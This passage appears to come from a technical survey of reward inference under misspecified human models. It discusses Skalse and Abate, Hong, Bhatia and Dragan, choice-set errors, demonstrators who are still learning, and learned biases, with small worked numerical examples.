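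These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of rewards makes a model count as fragile, even if the errors are small for most rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding some rewards in advance could avoid part of the problem, as long as the true reward isn't among them. For example, a learner restricted to weighted sums of "café" and "mud" can't add a bonus of 500 for entering the field and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it.

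### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they first show that a very small error in the model of the demonstrator can make the inferred reward badly wrong. This can happen when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, and the demonstrator drastically overvalues a tiny range of actions around each one the learner happens to record, but otherwise behaves as the model predicts. The model's overall error stays very small because these ranges are so narrow. Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice because the demonstrator's bias would have to match the recorded actions.

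Their main result is a limit on the average error. Let θ* be the true weights and θ̂ the inferred ones. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrator's real choices and the model's predictions under the true reward, which measures how badly the model predicts those choices. Then

average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ 2D / c.

The number c measures how sharply the model's fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. The condition c > 0 is called *strong log-concavity*.

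The published proof treats choices made under the true reward as if the person had made them under the inferred one. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same limit:

1. Maximum-likelihood fitting picks the weights under which the model predicts the choices best.
2. The true weights predict them worse by at most D, since D is their total shortfall and no shortfall can be negative.
3. Moving from the best weights to the true ones worsens the fit by at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖².
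4. So (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖² is at most D.

At the park gate, suppose the learner knows only that the path's advantage is between −3 and 3, and assumes a precision of 1. This gives c = 0.045. The true advantage is 1. At that value the model predicts that the walker takes the path on 73% of trips, but the walker takes it on 78%. D is therefore 0.0064, and the error is at most 0.53. The actual error is 0.27.

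This limit is consistent with Skalse and Abate's results because it is finite only if the learner rules out shaping. Shaping changes the reward without changing behaviour, so allowing it makes c equal to 0 and the limit infinite. Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, and treat ambiguity about the reward as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases.

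They also object to measuring error by the difference in weights. Two weak preferences can have nearly equal weights and still rank the options in opposite orders. Doubling a reward changes every weight but leaves the ranking the same. If the path's true advantage over the field were 0.2, underestimating it by 0.27 would make the field look better.

Strong log-concavity can fail even with a single unknown weight. Hong and colleagues give a small grid in which moving up is best when the weight is low or high, but not in between. A learner that observes a move up then has two separate ranges of weights to choose from.

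In their experiments, the learner had to infer only one number, either the reward at a goal or the position of a landing pad in Lunar Lander. The simulated demonstrators discounted the future too steeply, underestimated how often moves went astray or misjudged the power of the engines. In each case, a small mismatch between the model and the behaviour led to a small error in the inferred reward.

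Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to copy these recordings and treated it as the true model of a human player. As they blended more of this policy into a model of near-perfect play, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad shrank.

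This is good evidence that better models of people help when the reward has one unknown and the demonstrations determine it. It is weaker evidence for rewards with many unknowns. The blend was also certain to become exactly right eventually, whereas a researcher who improves a model by hand may fix one fault and leave another.

### Options the demonstrator did not have

A demonstrator can look unskilled because the learner is wrong about which options the demonstrator had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A learner that assumes she compared the two will infer that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

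The *choice set* is the set of options that the person chose from. It determines which options the sum in the Boltzmann formula covers.

Suppose the cheap packet is worth 2 more to her than the expensive one. Her real choice set contains only the expensive packet, so she buys it whatever her tastes, and the purchase gives no evidence about them. A learner that assumes she chose between both packets with a precision of 1 multiplies the odds that the expensive packet is worth 2 more to her, rather than 2 less, by 7.4 after each purchase. Ten purchases multiply the odds by nearly 500 million. If the learner already knew her tastes and was estimating her skill, the same purchases would be evidence that she chooses at random or worse.

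Freedman and colleagues point out that it is easy to detect when the learner's model omits an option that the person has. If the person does something that the model rules out, the model must be wrong, and the learner can fall back on a safe policy. The learner gets no such evidence when its model includes an option that the person lacks.

In one of their simulated grids, a person thought "goal" meant the end of the route, so they considered only routes that finished there. The best route under the true reward avoided the lava and finished elsewhere. The person demonstrated a long route through lava, and the learner assumed that the person had considered and rejected the lava-free route. The resulting policy earned 0.67 less than one learned with the correct choice set, in a task where reaching the goal was worth 2.

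Experiments in four other grids used randomly drawn choice sets. In at least half of the trials, the error did not make the learner's policy any worse. The worst results came when the person lacked the best option and also had options that the learner left out. Regret could then be ten times the maximum seen when only one of these conditions held. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst one in the learner's set, and the learner's estimate moves towards the opposite of the true reward.

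Freedman and colleagues prove that some errors about which options a person had cancel out on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, and each set is equally likely to be the one the person has or the one the learner assumes. Any harm from mistaking the first set for the second then equals the benefit from mistaking the second for the first. Real errors are probably less balanced. For example, a programmer who lists every route that a robot arm could follow will more often include options the operators never thought of than leave out options they had.

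### Demonstrators who are still learning

A novice may avoid an option because she can't yet use it well. Suppose a steep ski run is worth 5 to her if she skis it cleanly and −5 if she crashes, and she crashes 80% of the time. On average it is worth −3 to her, so she prefers an easy run worth 1. The Boltzmann model with Q* assumes that she will ski perfectly once she has chosen, so a learner that uses it infers that she dislikes steep runs. If the learner knows how often she crashes and how bad a crash is for her, it can work out that a clean run is worth 5.

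Hong and colleagues simulated novices by stopping a Lunar Lander program at different points in its training. The later they stopped it, the smaller the error in the inferred position of the landing pad. Each simulated novice had a fixed policy, so the experiment shows how much a beginner's mistakes mislead a learner that expects good play. It does not use the fact that beginners improve.

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, treat the improvement itself as evidence. They assume that the demonstrator moves from an old policy π₁ to a new policy π₂ by favouring the actions that would work out best if she otherwise carried on as before. The skier's new choice of run therefore depends on how well she skied last week. If the new policy follows the Boltzmann formula with these values, a reward that explains the change is

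r(s, a) = (1/β) [log π₂(a | s) + γ × (average KL divergence of π₂ from π₁ in the next state)],

up to potential shaping. When the policy has stopped changing, the second term is 0 and the formula reduces to the one that Cao and colleagues derived for a single fixed demonstrator. As with a fixed demonstrator, an unknown β affects only the scale of the reward.

The formula depends on how the demonstrator learns. A person may practise one manoeuvre while forgetting another, or pick up a bad habit from a lucky success. Under the formula, each change would count as evidence of what she wants. T-REX can instead rank her attempts by date, which requires only that later attempts are usually better.

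### Learning the bias from data

If no standard model fits, a learner might try to discover how the person plans by watching them in many tasks. The short-sighted walker shows why variety helps. Keep the kiosk one step away and move the café:

| Steps to the café | She picks the kiosk | Best far-sighted explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 73% | 73% |

The right-hand column assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and values of 15.3 for the kiosk and 17.5 for the café, chosen to reproduce the first and last rows. The true values are 4 and 8. With only those two rows, a learner couldn't tell that its discount factor was wrong. The middle row reveals the error, and a learner that can adjust the discount factor and both values will recover all three.

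That works because the learner is given the type of fault, a wrong discount factor. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to infer rewards without this information. They trained a neural network planner that takes a task and a reward and predicts what the person would do. The network learns the person's faults from demonstrations in many similar tasks, and the learner then searches for the reward that makes the network's predictions match the person's behaviour.

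Learning the planner could produce better reward estimates than assuming the wrong fault. But a neural network only approximates planning, and replacing an exact planner with one reduced accuracy by more than learning the fault improved it.

The method also had to assume that the person plans in the same way in every task, because otherwise the learner could explain the behavior in each task by a different planning fault. It also needed either some tasks with known rewards or a demonstrator who was already close to optimal. Without one of these, the learner would face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that a flexible enough planner can make any reward fit the behavior. According to Hong and colleagues, the study concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

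Assuming that demonstrators of unknown expertise are nearly optimal presupposes much of what the learner is supposed to find out. Calibrating on tasks with known rewards avoids this assumption. Ghosal and colleagues used such calibration to fit a single number, but fitting a whole planner takes far more data. If the demonstrators have different faults, the learner has to fit a separate planner for each of them. This approach also assumes that each demonstrator plans the same way in every task, which is false if she improves during the recordings.
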